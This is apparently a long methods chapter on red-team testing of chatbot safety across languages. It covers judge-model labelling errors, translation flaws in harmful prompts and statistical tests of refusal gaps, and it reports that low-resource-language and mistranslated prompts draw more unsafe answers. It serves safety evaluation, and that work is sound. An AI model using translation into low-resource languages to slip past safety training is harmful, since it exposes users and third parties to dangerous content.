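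Claude's safety filters stopped it from labelling 34 of the 800 answers, 12 in English and 22 in Somali, so Dahir labelled these by hand. All 12 English answers were refusals. Of the 22 Somali answers, 2 were refusals, 3 were compliances and 17 were unclear. Leaving out the 34 answers would have removed a tenth of the Somali compliances. A tester who uses a model as a judge should report how often it declines to label an answer in each language, since those answers may include the most harmful ones.

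### Model judges outside English

Researchers who use a language model to label answers often don't check its labels in the languages where checking matters most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used language models as judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge's labels with human or reference labels in at least one language, sometimes only in English. Eight papers reported no check of any kind, including three of the review's four papers on safety or toxicity.

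The most direct evidence for red-team tests comes from *TukaBench*. For each of six African languages, three native speakers labelled the answers of five models to the same 50 prompts, and the majority label became the reference. The table shows how often three model judges agreed with it:

| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Hausa | 70% | 76% | 74% |
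| Chichewa | 66% | 71% | 68% |
| Yoruba | 61% | 67% | 69% |
| Igbo | 58% | 65% | 67% |
| Amharic | 57% | 63% | 60% |

The 250 answers in each language come from 50 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly ±10 points if the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5. The 22-point difference between Swahili and Igbo for GPT-4.1 is too large to dismiss, but many of the smaller differences could be chance. Akinode and colleagues didn't do this check in English, so the table can't show how much agreement falls from English to other languages.

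Some of the disagreement comes from the task itself. In 85 of the 1,500 cases, 36 of them in Amharic, the three native speakers chose three different labels. Akinode and colleagues left these cases out. When native speakers can't agree on whether an answer is a refusal, there is no clear standard for a model to meet.

The published rates also suggest that GPT-4.1 labelled too many answers as refusals. The native speakers labelled 22% of GPT-4o's answers as refusals and 47% as compliances. On the full prompt sets in the same six languages, GPT-4.1 labelled 61% as refusals and 24% as compliances. The 50 prompts may have been harder than average, but even on the hardest of the three full sets, GPT-4.1 labelled more than half of the answers as refusals. If it often mistook other answers for refusals, *TukaBench* understates how much models comply in African languages.

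Other studies report better results. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a model judge agreed closely with native speakers on whether answers were safe or unsafe, with a kappa of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. Agreement was lower on a finer scale. Labelling answers as safe or unsafe is easier than the task in *TukaBench*, where the judge has to separate refusals from unclear answers.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated English answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and checked whether each of six judges gave every version of an answer the same label. For answers to prompts about violence and other obvious harms, the refusal labels were very consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha (which also corrects for chance) of 0.86 to 0.99. Labels for whether the answer was safe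 were less consistent, at 0.37 to 0.80. The translations were made by machine from sensible English answers, so the experiment doesn't show how the judges would handle the garbled Somali in Dahir's data.

Their results also show that percentage agreement can mislead. On requests for financial and other regulated advice, one judge's refusal labels matched across languages 99.9% of the time, yet its alpha was 0. The model being judged almost never refused these requests, so a judge that labelled every answer "not a refusal" would have matched just as well. Most answers in an English red-team test are refusals, so raw agreement can be very high there even if the judge is bad at finding compliances.

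A judge's general ability in a language doesn't reliably predict how well it labels answers in that language either. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models on parallel texts, mostly outside safety. According to the 2026 review, the models' verdicts agreed poorly across 25 languages, with an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved consistency. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), Tiny Aya scored highest of the tested judges on a Korean knowledge test but was the worst at judging safety in Korean. Testers therefore have to check the judge on actual answers in each language.

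### Correcting the rate

If the tester knows the two error rates, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true compliance rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the Swahili example, this gives (0.215 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 10%, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges.

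In practice, the tester has to estimate both error rates from answers that people have labelled by hand. Suppose the tester has 50 such answers in Swahili, ten of which are compliances. The judge labelled eight of those ten correctly and mislabelled six of the other 40. The estimated TPR and FPR are still 80% and 15%, but the Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94% for the TPR and from 7% to 29% for the FPR. With an FPR of 7%, the corrected compliance rate would be 20%. With an FPR of 29%, it would be negative, so false alarms alone could explain every compliance the judge reported.

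An approximate standard error for the corrected rate combines all three sources of uncertainty:

standard error = √[Var(observed rate) + α² × Var(TPR) + (1 − α)² × Var(FPR)] / (TPR − FPR)

For a test with 100 Swahili prompts, the observed rate of 21.5% has a margin of error of about ±8 points. Correcting the rate for labelling errors would widen the margin to ±12 even if the error rates were known exactly, because the correction divides by TPR − FPR, which magnifies the sampling error. Estimating the error rates from the 50 hand-labelled answers widens it further, to ±20. Using 1,000 prompts instead of 100 would narrow it only to about ±16, because the error rates would still be estimated from the same 50 answers.

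When compliance is rare, most of the uncertainty added by the correction comes from estimating the FPR, so hand-labelling more non-compliant answers helps most. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to choose the mix of hand-labelled answers that narrows it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together. For example, if a judge labels 50% of compliant answers and 40% of other answers as compliant, the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by ten.

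*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, includes uncertainty about its labelling model's error rates in its published intervals. The researchers used the model to decide whether pairs of review comments made similar points, and checked it on 164 hand-labelled pairs. Each time they resampled their main data, they also drew new values for the model's error rates. They still had to assume that the error rates were the same for all 65,704 pairs in the main data.

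In a multilingual test, error rates measured in English can't be used to correct the Somali compliance rate. Fifty hand-labelled English answers give almost no information about how often the judge mistakes incoherent Somali for compliance, especially if none of the English answers was incoherent. The tester needs a separate hand-labelled set for each language, and the uncertainty from both sets must be included when comparing two corrected rates.

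## Whether a translated prompt is the same test

Even with perfect labels, a comparison between languages assumes that the prompts ask for the same thing with the same force in each language. If a translator turns a question about selling illegal drugs into one about selling medicine, the chatbot may well answer it, and the tester could then record a safety failure due more to the translation than to the chatbot.

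### How a translation changes the request

This happens even in careful work, such as the native speakers' translations of MultiJail. Zhang and colleagues later asked other native speakers to check all 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. These reviewers rated 40 translations as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. Some errors removed the harmful part of the request:

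| English prompt asks how or whether to | Language | The translation asks how or whether to |
|---|---|---|
| hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm | Bengali | heat up a car |
| sell drugs to children | Bengali | sell medicine to children |
| "roofie" (drug) someone's drink | Chinese | secretly drink someone else's drink |
| "nuke" a country | Bengali | let a country build nuclear weapons |

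If 40 poor translations in 945 is a typical rate, a set of fifteen translated prompts has a 48% chance of containing at least one. Each prompt in that set accounts for almost 7 percentage points of the compliance rate.

A translation can also keep a request's meaning but change its force, since polite or formal phrasing may make it sound less threatening than the English original. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, used language models to translate seven English test sets into 11 languages, and required that the translations make harmful requests neither softer nor more intense. Translation models have safety training, so they sometimes tone down a harmful prompt or refuse to translate it. A tester who drops the refused prompts may end up with a milder set in the other language than in English.

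Al Sahili and colleagues found that 1.2% of the items they audited were still in English after translation, although all of them had passed the automatic format checks. Leftover English makes a chatbot's behavior in the two languages look more alike than it is.

Some prompts lose their harm even when the translation is flawless. For example, MultiJail contains a request for an American politician's Social Security number, which may mean little to someone reading the Bengali translation in Bangladesh.

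Testers also have to decide whether to translate the system prompt. In his follow-up study, Dahir put the same English system prompt before the English and the Somali prompts. This kept the text identical, but only the Somali tests mixed two languages. Translating the system prompt would remove the mixture but add another translation that could be wrong. The better choice depends on what the test should represent. If a company serves all its users with one English system prompt, testers should leave it in English.

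### The pilot's French, Swahili and Somali prompts

In *The Cliff Below Which Safety Training Vanishes*, Dahir describes his French and Swahili as "surface fluency only". This matters much less for the French result than for the Swahili one, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused all fifteen French prompts. A translation that loses the harmful part of a request should make a refusal less likely, so the harm was apparently still recognisable in every prompt.

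The model refused seven of the fifteen Swahili prompts. Dahir was not in a good position to judge whether the other eight still asked for something harmful. If three of them didn't, the refusal rate on the valid prompts would be 7 out of 12, or 58%, instead of 47%.

Serious mistranslations are less likely in Somali, Dahir's native language, but a request can have several correct Somali translations. If Dahir is right that English loan words explain the five compliances, two translators could both write good Somali and get different compliance counts because one used more loan words.

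The car-hacking prompt is a counterexample to his explanation, and the evidence for it is otherwise thin. Two of his three examples of English loan words, *barnaamij* (program) and *shabakad* (network), come from Arabic. Technical loan words also tend to occur in requests about technology, so the topic rather than the loan words could have made the difference. Writing each of the fifteen requests once with loan words and once without them would separate the two explanations.

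### Differential item functioning

People who design school tests have long dealt with a similar problem. If a maths test includes a question about cricket scores, pupils who have never watched cricket may get it wrong more often than cricket fans who are equally good at maths. When a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability, this is called differential item functioning. A lower average score in one group is not enough to show it, because the groups may differ in ability.

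In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to chatbots. The chatbots are the test-takers, the harmful prompts are the questions, a safe answer counts as correct, and the languages take the place of the groups. Their model comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The probability of a safe answer is

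P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when x is 0 and approaches 100% as x grows. The terms in the first inner bracket describe the chatbot, and those in the second describe the prompt:

| Term | Belongs to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | a model | robustness: how reliably the model gives safe answers in general |
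| δ | a model in one language | how much safer or less safe this model is in this language than in English |
| β | a prompt | hardness: how easily the English prompt draws unsafe answers |
| γ | a language | how much harder the language makes all prompts |
| τ | a prompt in one language | extra hardness of this prompt in this language |
| α | a prompt | how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

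For English, δ, γ and τ are 0 by definition, so English serves as the baseline.

In this invented example, α = 1 throughout. A fairly robust model (θ = 2) answers an easy English prompt (β = −1) safely with probability σ(3), or 95%. In Swahili, the model is slightly less safe (δ = −0.5) and all prompts are slightly harder (γ = 0.5). If the prompt is ordinary (τ = 0), the probability falls to σ(2), or 88%. If the prompt has its own language gap (τ = 2), the probability falls to σ(0), or 50%.

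The drop from 95% to 88% affects every prompt of this kind, so the tester can attribute it to the model and the language. The further drop to 50% affects only one prompt, so the tester has reason to check its translation. But τ is only what the other terms don't explain. It could come from a mistranslation, a foreign cultural reference or a real gap in the safety training on that topic in Swahili.

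### Anchor prompts and the need for data

The data alone can't separate γ from τ. If we raise γ for Swahili by 1 and lower τ for every Swahili prompt by 1, all the probabilities stay the same. The method therefore needs anchor prompts, which the researchers assume have no gap of their own in any language. They then attribute any remaining difference on the anchors to the language or the model.

Zhang and colleagues chose 40 anchors from MultiJail's 315 prompts. They first excluded prompts that received safe answers less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, because these reveal little about differences. From the rest, they kept the 40 with the smallest average difference in behavior between English and each of the other languages. In the model, they held τ close to zero for these anchors and assumed that most gaps for the other prompts are small unless the data show otherwise.

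Choosing anchors is partly circular, since the researchers need a common scale to find good anchors and good anchors to fix the scale. They tested the procedure on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had gaps. When half the prompts had gaps, equally often in both directions, only 4% of the chosen anchors were bad. With a mixture of gaps modelled on the real data, 27% were bad. When all the gaps went in the same direction, 60% were bad, which is worse than choosing anchors at random.

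The last case matters for translation. If translators soften most prompts a little when putting them into Swahili, the method would attribute much of the effect to γ, and the effect of the softening would look like a property of Swahili.

The method also needs a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers from each of 61 model configurations to each of 315 prompts in each of ten languages, about 1.9 million answers, to estimate more than 4,000 unknown quantities. Applied to Dahir's pilot, the same equation would have 99 unknowns, including 60 values of τ, to estimate from only 75 answers.

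Testing only one model can't show whether that model is weak in Somali or Somali is difficult for chatbots in general, however many answers it gives. A small test can take into account that some prompts get unusual results in one language, but it can't estimate how large those effects are.

### Translation quality and the largest gaps

The 61 configurations come from 16 models in the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them tested at four sampling settings. GPT-5.2 judged the answers. Two authors checked 300 of its labels and agreed with its division into safe and unsafe in 93% and 97% of cases.

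Zhang and colleagues then compared the estimated gaps with four automatic measures of translation quality. Better translations had slightly smaller gaps, with a correlation of about −0.10. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation explained, so translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in τ.

Translations are still worth checking. The figure comes from a prompt set in which most translations were good, so quality could not explain much. The automatic measures are also noisy, which hides part of any relationship with τ. Their average correlation with the native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali and only 0.09 in Chinese. The native speakers' own ratings had almost no correlation with τ either, but translations they rated poor or unintelligible had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for those rated good or excellent.

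A few bad translations distorted the results considerably. The prompts with the most extreme gaps included six severe mistranslations, among them those in the table above, when chance would have put about two there. The Bengali version of the hot-wiring prompt had a τ of 8.2, and the chatbots gave "safe" answers to it only 43% of the time. Many of the "unsafe" answers may have only explained how to warm up a car.

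But mistranslation isn't the full explanation even for this prompt. The prompt accounts for seven of the fifteen largest gaps in the study, each in a different language. One of them is Thai, with a τ of 7.9, and the reviewers did not count the Thai version among the severe mistranslations. Perhaps the English word "hot-wire" itself triggers refusals more often than an accurate description of the same act in another language.

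The native speakers also examined 30 prompts that had perfect translations and very large gaps. In 12, they found something culturally foreign or a shift in how threatening the request sounded. The sample is small, and without the same labels for prompts with small gaps, it's hard to tell whether 12 out of 30 is unusual. Zhang and colleagues present cultural differences only as a plausible contributing factor.

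### When English is the least safe language

In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest rate of unsafe answers of all ten languages. Of those 22, 16 are versions of Grok, four of DeepSeek and two of Claude. Different sampling settings of one model are not independent evidence. When Zhang and colleagues used each of the 16 models only once, English was the least safe language for six of them.

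Poor comprehension could make other languages look safer than English, so Zhang and colleagues checked for it in Grok. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, went through Grok's answers in four languages and marked those that showed a failure to understand the prompt. The researchers then left these answers, along with blocked requests, out of the total:

| Language | Answers showing incomprehension | Unsafe answers, before correction | Unsafe answers, after correction |
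|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

No rate changed by as much as one percentage point, so incomprehension does not explain why Grok was less safe in English.

This result may not carry over to weaker models. In Dahir's follow-up, 81 of Llama's 100 Somali answers were unclear. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a study of models that use external tools, audited 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi that a judge had labelled as not harmful. The answers came from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, about the size of those Dahir tested. Only 40% were genuine refusals, and in just over half, the model had objected to the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

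Another possible explanation for Grok's results is that the MultiJail prompts were written in English, and an attack may work best in its original language. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely to be the main cause, because all the models received the same translations, yet only some families did worst in English. They also found the reversal in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, a different set of prompts translated with Google Translate.

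Neither reply settles the matter. A model that already refuses nearly everything in English has little room to become safer when translation weakens a prompt, so weak translations could affect some model families much more than others. The XSafety prompts were also written in English first. Eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT configurations did worst in English on XSafety than on MultiJail, so whether a model is least safe in English seems to depend on the prompts as well as the model.

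Another research group has found the same pattern, though. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of 200 original English prompts from HarmBench and to an average of 5.3% of the translated versions. Testers who only look for worse results outside English could miss such cases.

### Translating only part of a prompt

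A "translated" prompt may still be partly in English because of loan words, English names or an English system prompt. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which part is in which language. They divided each of 190 harmful prompts into a request, such as "write a script", and an operation, such as "exploit vulnerabilities" in a computer system. They translated the request, the operation, both or neither into Chinese or Spanish, and left the connecting words and the system prompt in English.

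The main comparison is between prompts with only the request translated and prompts with only the operation translated. This table shows how much more often each model refused when the request was the translated part:

| Model | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.3 points | +5.3 points |
| DeepSeek | +5.3 points | −0.5 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.5 points | +1.6 points |
| Mistral Small 4 | +13.7 points | +2.6 points |

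The differences of about 5 points were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Mistral's 13.7-point difference was, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 19 points, but the researchers added Mistral only after seeing the results for Gemini and DeepSeek. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of the prompts in every combination, so its refusal rates could differ by at most 3 points.

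The operation is usually the longer part, so translating it also replaces more of the English text. Zhou and colleagues point out that their design can't separate the effect of translating the operation from the effect of translating more text. Either effect is a problem for a tester because, at least for Mistral, two prompts with the same meaning and the same two languages can have clearly different refusal rates.

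They also asked Gemini to restate the request in each mixed prompt, and it got both parts right for 70% of the prompts. Limiting the comparison to prompts it had understood changed the two Gemini differences only slightly, to 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese. Misunderstanding therefore probably doesn't explain those differences, although dropping prompts also changed the sample.

The study also shows that automatic translation checks can remove whole categories of requests from a prompt set. Claude Haiku checked whether each prompt kept the intent of the original. It rejected 24 English prompts, all about copyright, even though they were identical to their originals. The researchers kept a request only if all its versions passed, which removed every copyright request from the analysis and left only 3 of the 20 requests about chemical and biological weapons.

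### Literal and localised prompts

A literal translation keeps the original's references, such as the FBI. A localised prompt replaces them with equivalents for local readers, such as their own country's police. Either can reasonably be called the same test, since literal translation keeps the subject of the request the same, while localisation is meant to keep the prompt equally natural and equally threatening.

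Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, prepared both translated and localised prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected Google Translate's output, wrote the localised versions and reviewed one another's work. The researchers studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Because they consider model judges unreliable in these languages, they examined the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt, instead of counting refusals.

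Harmful and harmless English prompts produce different hidden states in a model, and researchers call the average difference a refusal direction. Oppong and colleagues measured how much of this English difference reappears in the other languages. It was less than 10% in nearly every combination of model and language. The main exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%.

Localising the prompts had no consistent effect. For Llama in Swahili, the figure was 27.3% for literal prompts and 27.7% for localised ones. For other combinations of model and language, it rose or fell. The researchers also calculated the probability that a model would produce one of several standard refusal phrases, which averaged 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. These are not refusal rates, because a model can refuse in other words, so they are not enough to support the paper's claim that the models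 "fail to initiate a refusal in over 98.8% of cases".

Neuwinger and colleagues counted answers to harmful prompts translated into as many as 60 languages. They replaced the dangerous words with blanks before translating, then filled the blanks with either generic terms or local groups, places and events. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers rated the prompts in 11 of the languages 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness, though most of these languages had only one or two raters.

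On the HarmBench prompts, localising lowered the attack success rate for five of seven leading models. The rate fell from 5.3% to 2.6% for Llama-3.3-70B but rose from 10.1% to 12.2% for Apertus-8B. A tester who compares literal English prompts with localised Somali ones therefore changes both the language and the localisation, and can't predict whether localising will raise or lower the rate.

Two versions of a prompt can also have similar average success rates but succeed on different requests. When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the rest of the wording the same, the generic and local versions succeeded about equally often, but of the requests that succeeded in at least one version, only 40% to 45% succeeded in both. A local reference can also make a request more serious than the original, as the researchers acknowledge, but they gave each localised prompt the same harm label as its English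 source.

### What a small test can do

With fifteen prompts, a native speaker can check every translation in an hour or two. Larger studies usually check a sample. For *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), human annotators proofread 100 randomly chosen machine translations in each language and agreed with about 97% of them. That rate is reassuring for a set of thousands, but the remaining 3% could include the prompts that decide the result of a small test.

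The reviewer should rate the meaning and the force of each translation separately, since a prompt can be accurate but too polite. It's best to do this before running the test, because a reviewer who already knows that the model answered a prompt may look harder for faults in the translation.

If no second native speaker is available to review the translations, back-translation is a partial substitute. A translation program, or someone who has not seen the original, translates the prompt back into English, and the tester compares the two English versions. This would have caught the Bengali prompt about heating a car. Back-translation is much worse at catching changes of tone, and a good translator may hide a clumsy sentence by guessing what it was meant to say and repairing it. Software that scores the similarity of the two English texts may instead penalise a harmless synonym.

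Testing two independent translations of each prompt shows how much the translator's choices affect the results. Suppose a model at temperature 0 refuses 7 of 15 Swahili prompts in one translation and 10 in the other, with different results for five of the requests. The refusal rate is 47% or 67% depending on the translator, and a tester with only one translation would not have seen this difference. Rewording alone changes some answers, so the tester can also send two English wordings of each request to see whether a difference this large is unusual. The second translation doesn't double the sample, which is still fifteen requests.

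Testers should also publish the result for every prompt, including the original and translated texts, the model's answer and the label. Al Sahili and colleagues gave each translated prompt the identifier of its English source so that readers can compare the same request across languages. Dahir has published the data from his pilot, so a fluent Swahili speaker can check the eight prompts the model did not refuse. If three are faulty, the remaining twelve Swahili prompts can be fairly compared only with the same twelve in English.

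## Testing whether two languages differ

Even if every translation and label is correct, counts can differ between two languages because of which prompts the tester chose. In the pilot described in *The Cliff Below Which Safety Training Vanishes*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused all 15 prompts in English, 14 in Arabic and 7 in Swahili. A significance test measures how likely chance would be to produce gaps that large.

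### The null hypothesis and the p-value

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, in this case that the model has the same true refusal rate in both languages. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions behind the calculation are true. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

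A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that there is a 1% chance that the two languages are alike. This common misreading is the first of 25 listed by Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They also point out that a small p-value counts against the whole set of assumptions without showing which one is wrong. The refusal rates may really differ, but a biased judge or a set of near-duplicate prompts can also produce a small p-value.

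### Fisher's exact test for separate prompt sets

Fisher's exact test is for testers who use different prompts in each language. It takes the total number of refusals as fixed and calculates how likely each split between the two languages would be if language made no difference. In that case, every way of assigning the refusals to the answers would be equally likely.

The pilot has 15 answers in English and 15 in Swahili. Eight answers were not refusals, all of them in Swahili. There are 5,852,925 ways to choose eight answers out of 30, and 6,435 of them contain only Swahili answers. If language made no difference, the probability of this result would be 0.0011. A two-sided test also counts the equally unlikely result that all eight were in English, so p = 0.0022. A two-sided test is normally appropriate because some chatbots are less safe in English than in other languages.

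In general, if n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts and K is the total number of refusals, the probability of exactly a refusals in the first language is

P(a) = C(n₁, a) × C(n₂, K − a) / C(n₁ + n₂, K)

The two-sided p-value is the sum of these probabilities over all values of a that are no more likely than the observed one.

### McNemar's test for the same prompts

The pilot used the same fifteen requests in every language, so each Swahili answer can be paired with the English answer to the same request. McNemar's test compares the two languages using these pairs. A pair doesn't favour either language if the model refused the request in both or in neither, so the test uses only the discordant pairs, in which the model refused in one language but not in the other.

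If language makes no difference, a discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Let b be the number of requests refused only in English and c the number refused only in the other language. The exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, min(b, c))] / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Because the model refused every English prompt in the pilot, every answer in another language that was not a refusal belongs to a discordant pair. For Swahili, all eight discordant pairs go the same way, which has the same probability as eight heads or eight tails in a row: 2 × (½)⁸, or 0.008.

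| Compared with English | Refusals out of 15 | Discordant pairs | Fisher's p | McNemar's p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Arabic | 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swahili | 7 | 8 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Somali | 0 | 15 | 0.00000001 | 0.00006 |

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the Swahili and Somali gaps. The Arabic comparison has only one non-refusal, which had to fall in one language or the other, so it is no evidence of a difference.

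### When pairing helps

McNemar's p-values for Swahili and Somali are larger than Fisher's, even though pairing has a reputation for making tests more sensitive. In McNemar's test, each of the eight Swahili failures has a one in two chance of falling on the Swahili side. In Fisher's test, the first has a chance of 15 in 30, the second has 14 in 29 because one Swahili place is already taken, and so on down to 8 in 23 for the eighth. The product of these probabilities is smaller than (½)⁸.

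Pairing also can't add information here. When a model refuses every request in English, we can't tell from those results which requests it is more likely to comply with, so the test has no shared pattern to remove.

Pairing helps when a model tends to refuse the same requests in both languages. Suppose it refuses 60 of 100 requests in English and 50 in Swahili. Fisher's test gives p = 0.20 regardless of which requests they are. McNemar's result depends on the overlap:

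| Refused in both | Only in English | Only in Swahili | McNemar's p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 48 | 12 | 2 | 0.01 |

In the first row, the overlap is what we would expect if refusals in the two languages were independent, so pairing doesn't help. In the second row, the model treats most requests the same way in both languages, and nearly all of the few exceptions go in the same direction.

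Fisher's test is valid only if the two sets of answers are independent, so McNemar's test is the right choice for the pilot even though it gives larger p-values.

### The smallest test that can reach significance

The exact two-sided McNemar test cannot reach p < 0.05 with fewer than six discordant pairs, even if the tester used a thousand prompts. Five discordant pairs that all go the same way give a p-value of 2 × (½)⁵, or 0.0625, and six give 0.031. Fisher's test also has a minimum p-value. With three prompts per language, the most extreme result (three refusals against none) gives p = 0.10, and with four prompts it gives 0.029.

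In a test like the pilot, with fifteen prompts per language and no failures in English, Fisher's test reaches significance only if the model refuses ten or fewer prompts in the other language. McNemar's test requires nine or fewer.

The exact McNemar test gives fewer false alarms than its nominal rate implies. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. With 10 to 30 pairs, the rate averaged 0.9%, compared with the nominal 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. The mid-p version's false-alarm rate did not exceed 5% in any of the scenarios.

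The mid-p version gives p = 0.004 for Swahili. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends it for small tests of AI systems. Testers should choose the version before they see the results, because only the mid-p version can reach significance with five discordant pairs.

### An interval for the difference

A p-value doesn't show how large the gap might be. For that, the tester needs a confidence interval for the difference between the two rates. Newcombe's method builds it from the Wilson intervals for the individual rates. If p₁ and p₂ are the observed rates, with Wilson limits l₁ to u₁ and l₂ to u₂, the limits for the difference d = p₁ − p₂ are

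lower limit = d − √[(p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²]

upper limit = d + √[(u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²]

This version treats the two sets of prompts as separate. For paired answers, Arawjo recommends a method by Bonett and Price, which adds one to each of the two discordant counts and two to the number of pairs before applying the textbook formula. Applied to the pilot, the two methods give these 95% intervals, in percentage points:

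| Compared with English | Observed gap | Newcombe | Bonett and Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0 | −20 to +20 | −16 to +16 |
| Arabic | +7 | −14 to +30 | −14 to +26 |
| Swahili | +53 | +22 to +75 | +18 to +76 |
| Somali | +100 | +71 to +100 | +66 to +100 |

For Arabic, p = 1, but the true refusal rate could be as much as 30 points lower than in English, or 14 points higher. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the model is equally safe in both languages, because the test couldn't detect a difference.

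The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that researchers make fewer mistakes when they read confidence intervals than when they read significance tests. In particular, with intervals they are less likely to declare that an effect is definitely present or absent.

### Equivalence testing

A tester who wants to show that a chatbot is about as safe in Arabic as in English needs an equivalence test. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference in compliance rates that would not matter in practice. The test supports equivalence if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between the negative and positive values of the margin. Testers usually use a 90% interval because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out differences above the positive value and one to rule out differences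 below the negative value.

For English and French in the pilot, the 90% Newcombe interval for the difference runs from −15 to +15 points. Fifteen prompts per language are therefore too few to establish equivalence within 10 points, even if both scores are perfect. If the true refusal rate were 90% in both languages, a tester would need about 155 prompts per language for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 points, and more than 600 for a margin of 5 points.

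Medical researchers use a one-sided version, the noninferiority trial, to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the standard one. Flandre (2011), in *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*, reanalysed eleven such HIV trials, most with margins of about 12 points. In two, the conclusion depended on the type of interval. In one of the two, which had a margin of 12 points, the textbook interval for the difference in success rates ended at −11.8, just inside the margin, but Newcombe's ended at −12.1, just outside.

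The margin and the method both have to be fixed in advance, or a tester could choose whichever combination makes two languages look equivalent.

### SomaliBench: four large gaps

For the 100 prompt pairs in *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir reports the discordant pairs, exact McNemar p-values and bootstrap intervals for the gaps between English and Somali. The last column below gives the Bonett-Price interval for the same counts:

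| Model | Gap | Refused only in English / only in Somali | McNemar's p | Bootstrap interval | Bonett and Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 93 / 0 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 88 to 98 | 85 to 97 |
| Aya-23-8B | 78 | 82 / 4 | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 68 to 87 | 66 to 87 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 71 | 73 / 2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 61 to 80 | 60 to 80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40 | 40 / 0 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 31 to 50 | 29 to 49 |

Arawjo found in simulations that bootstrap intervals for paired yes-or-no data contain the true difference less often than they should, even with 100 pairs. Using a different method here reduces the lower limits by one to three points, which doesn't matter much because even the smallest gap is almost certainly above 25 points.

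Aya refused only five prompts in Somali. The discordant pairs, unlike the totals, show that it had not refused four of these in English. This is another sign that its Somali refusals have little to do with recognising harm.

These p-values apply to refusals. Dahir doesn't test the difference in compliance, but his counts are enough to test it. Llama complied with none of the English prompts and 12 of the Somali ones, which gives 12 discordant pairs and p = 0.0005. Gemma complied with none of the English prompts and 10 of the Somali ones, which gives p = 0.002. Qwen complied with four prompts in each language, which shows no sign of a difference.

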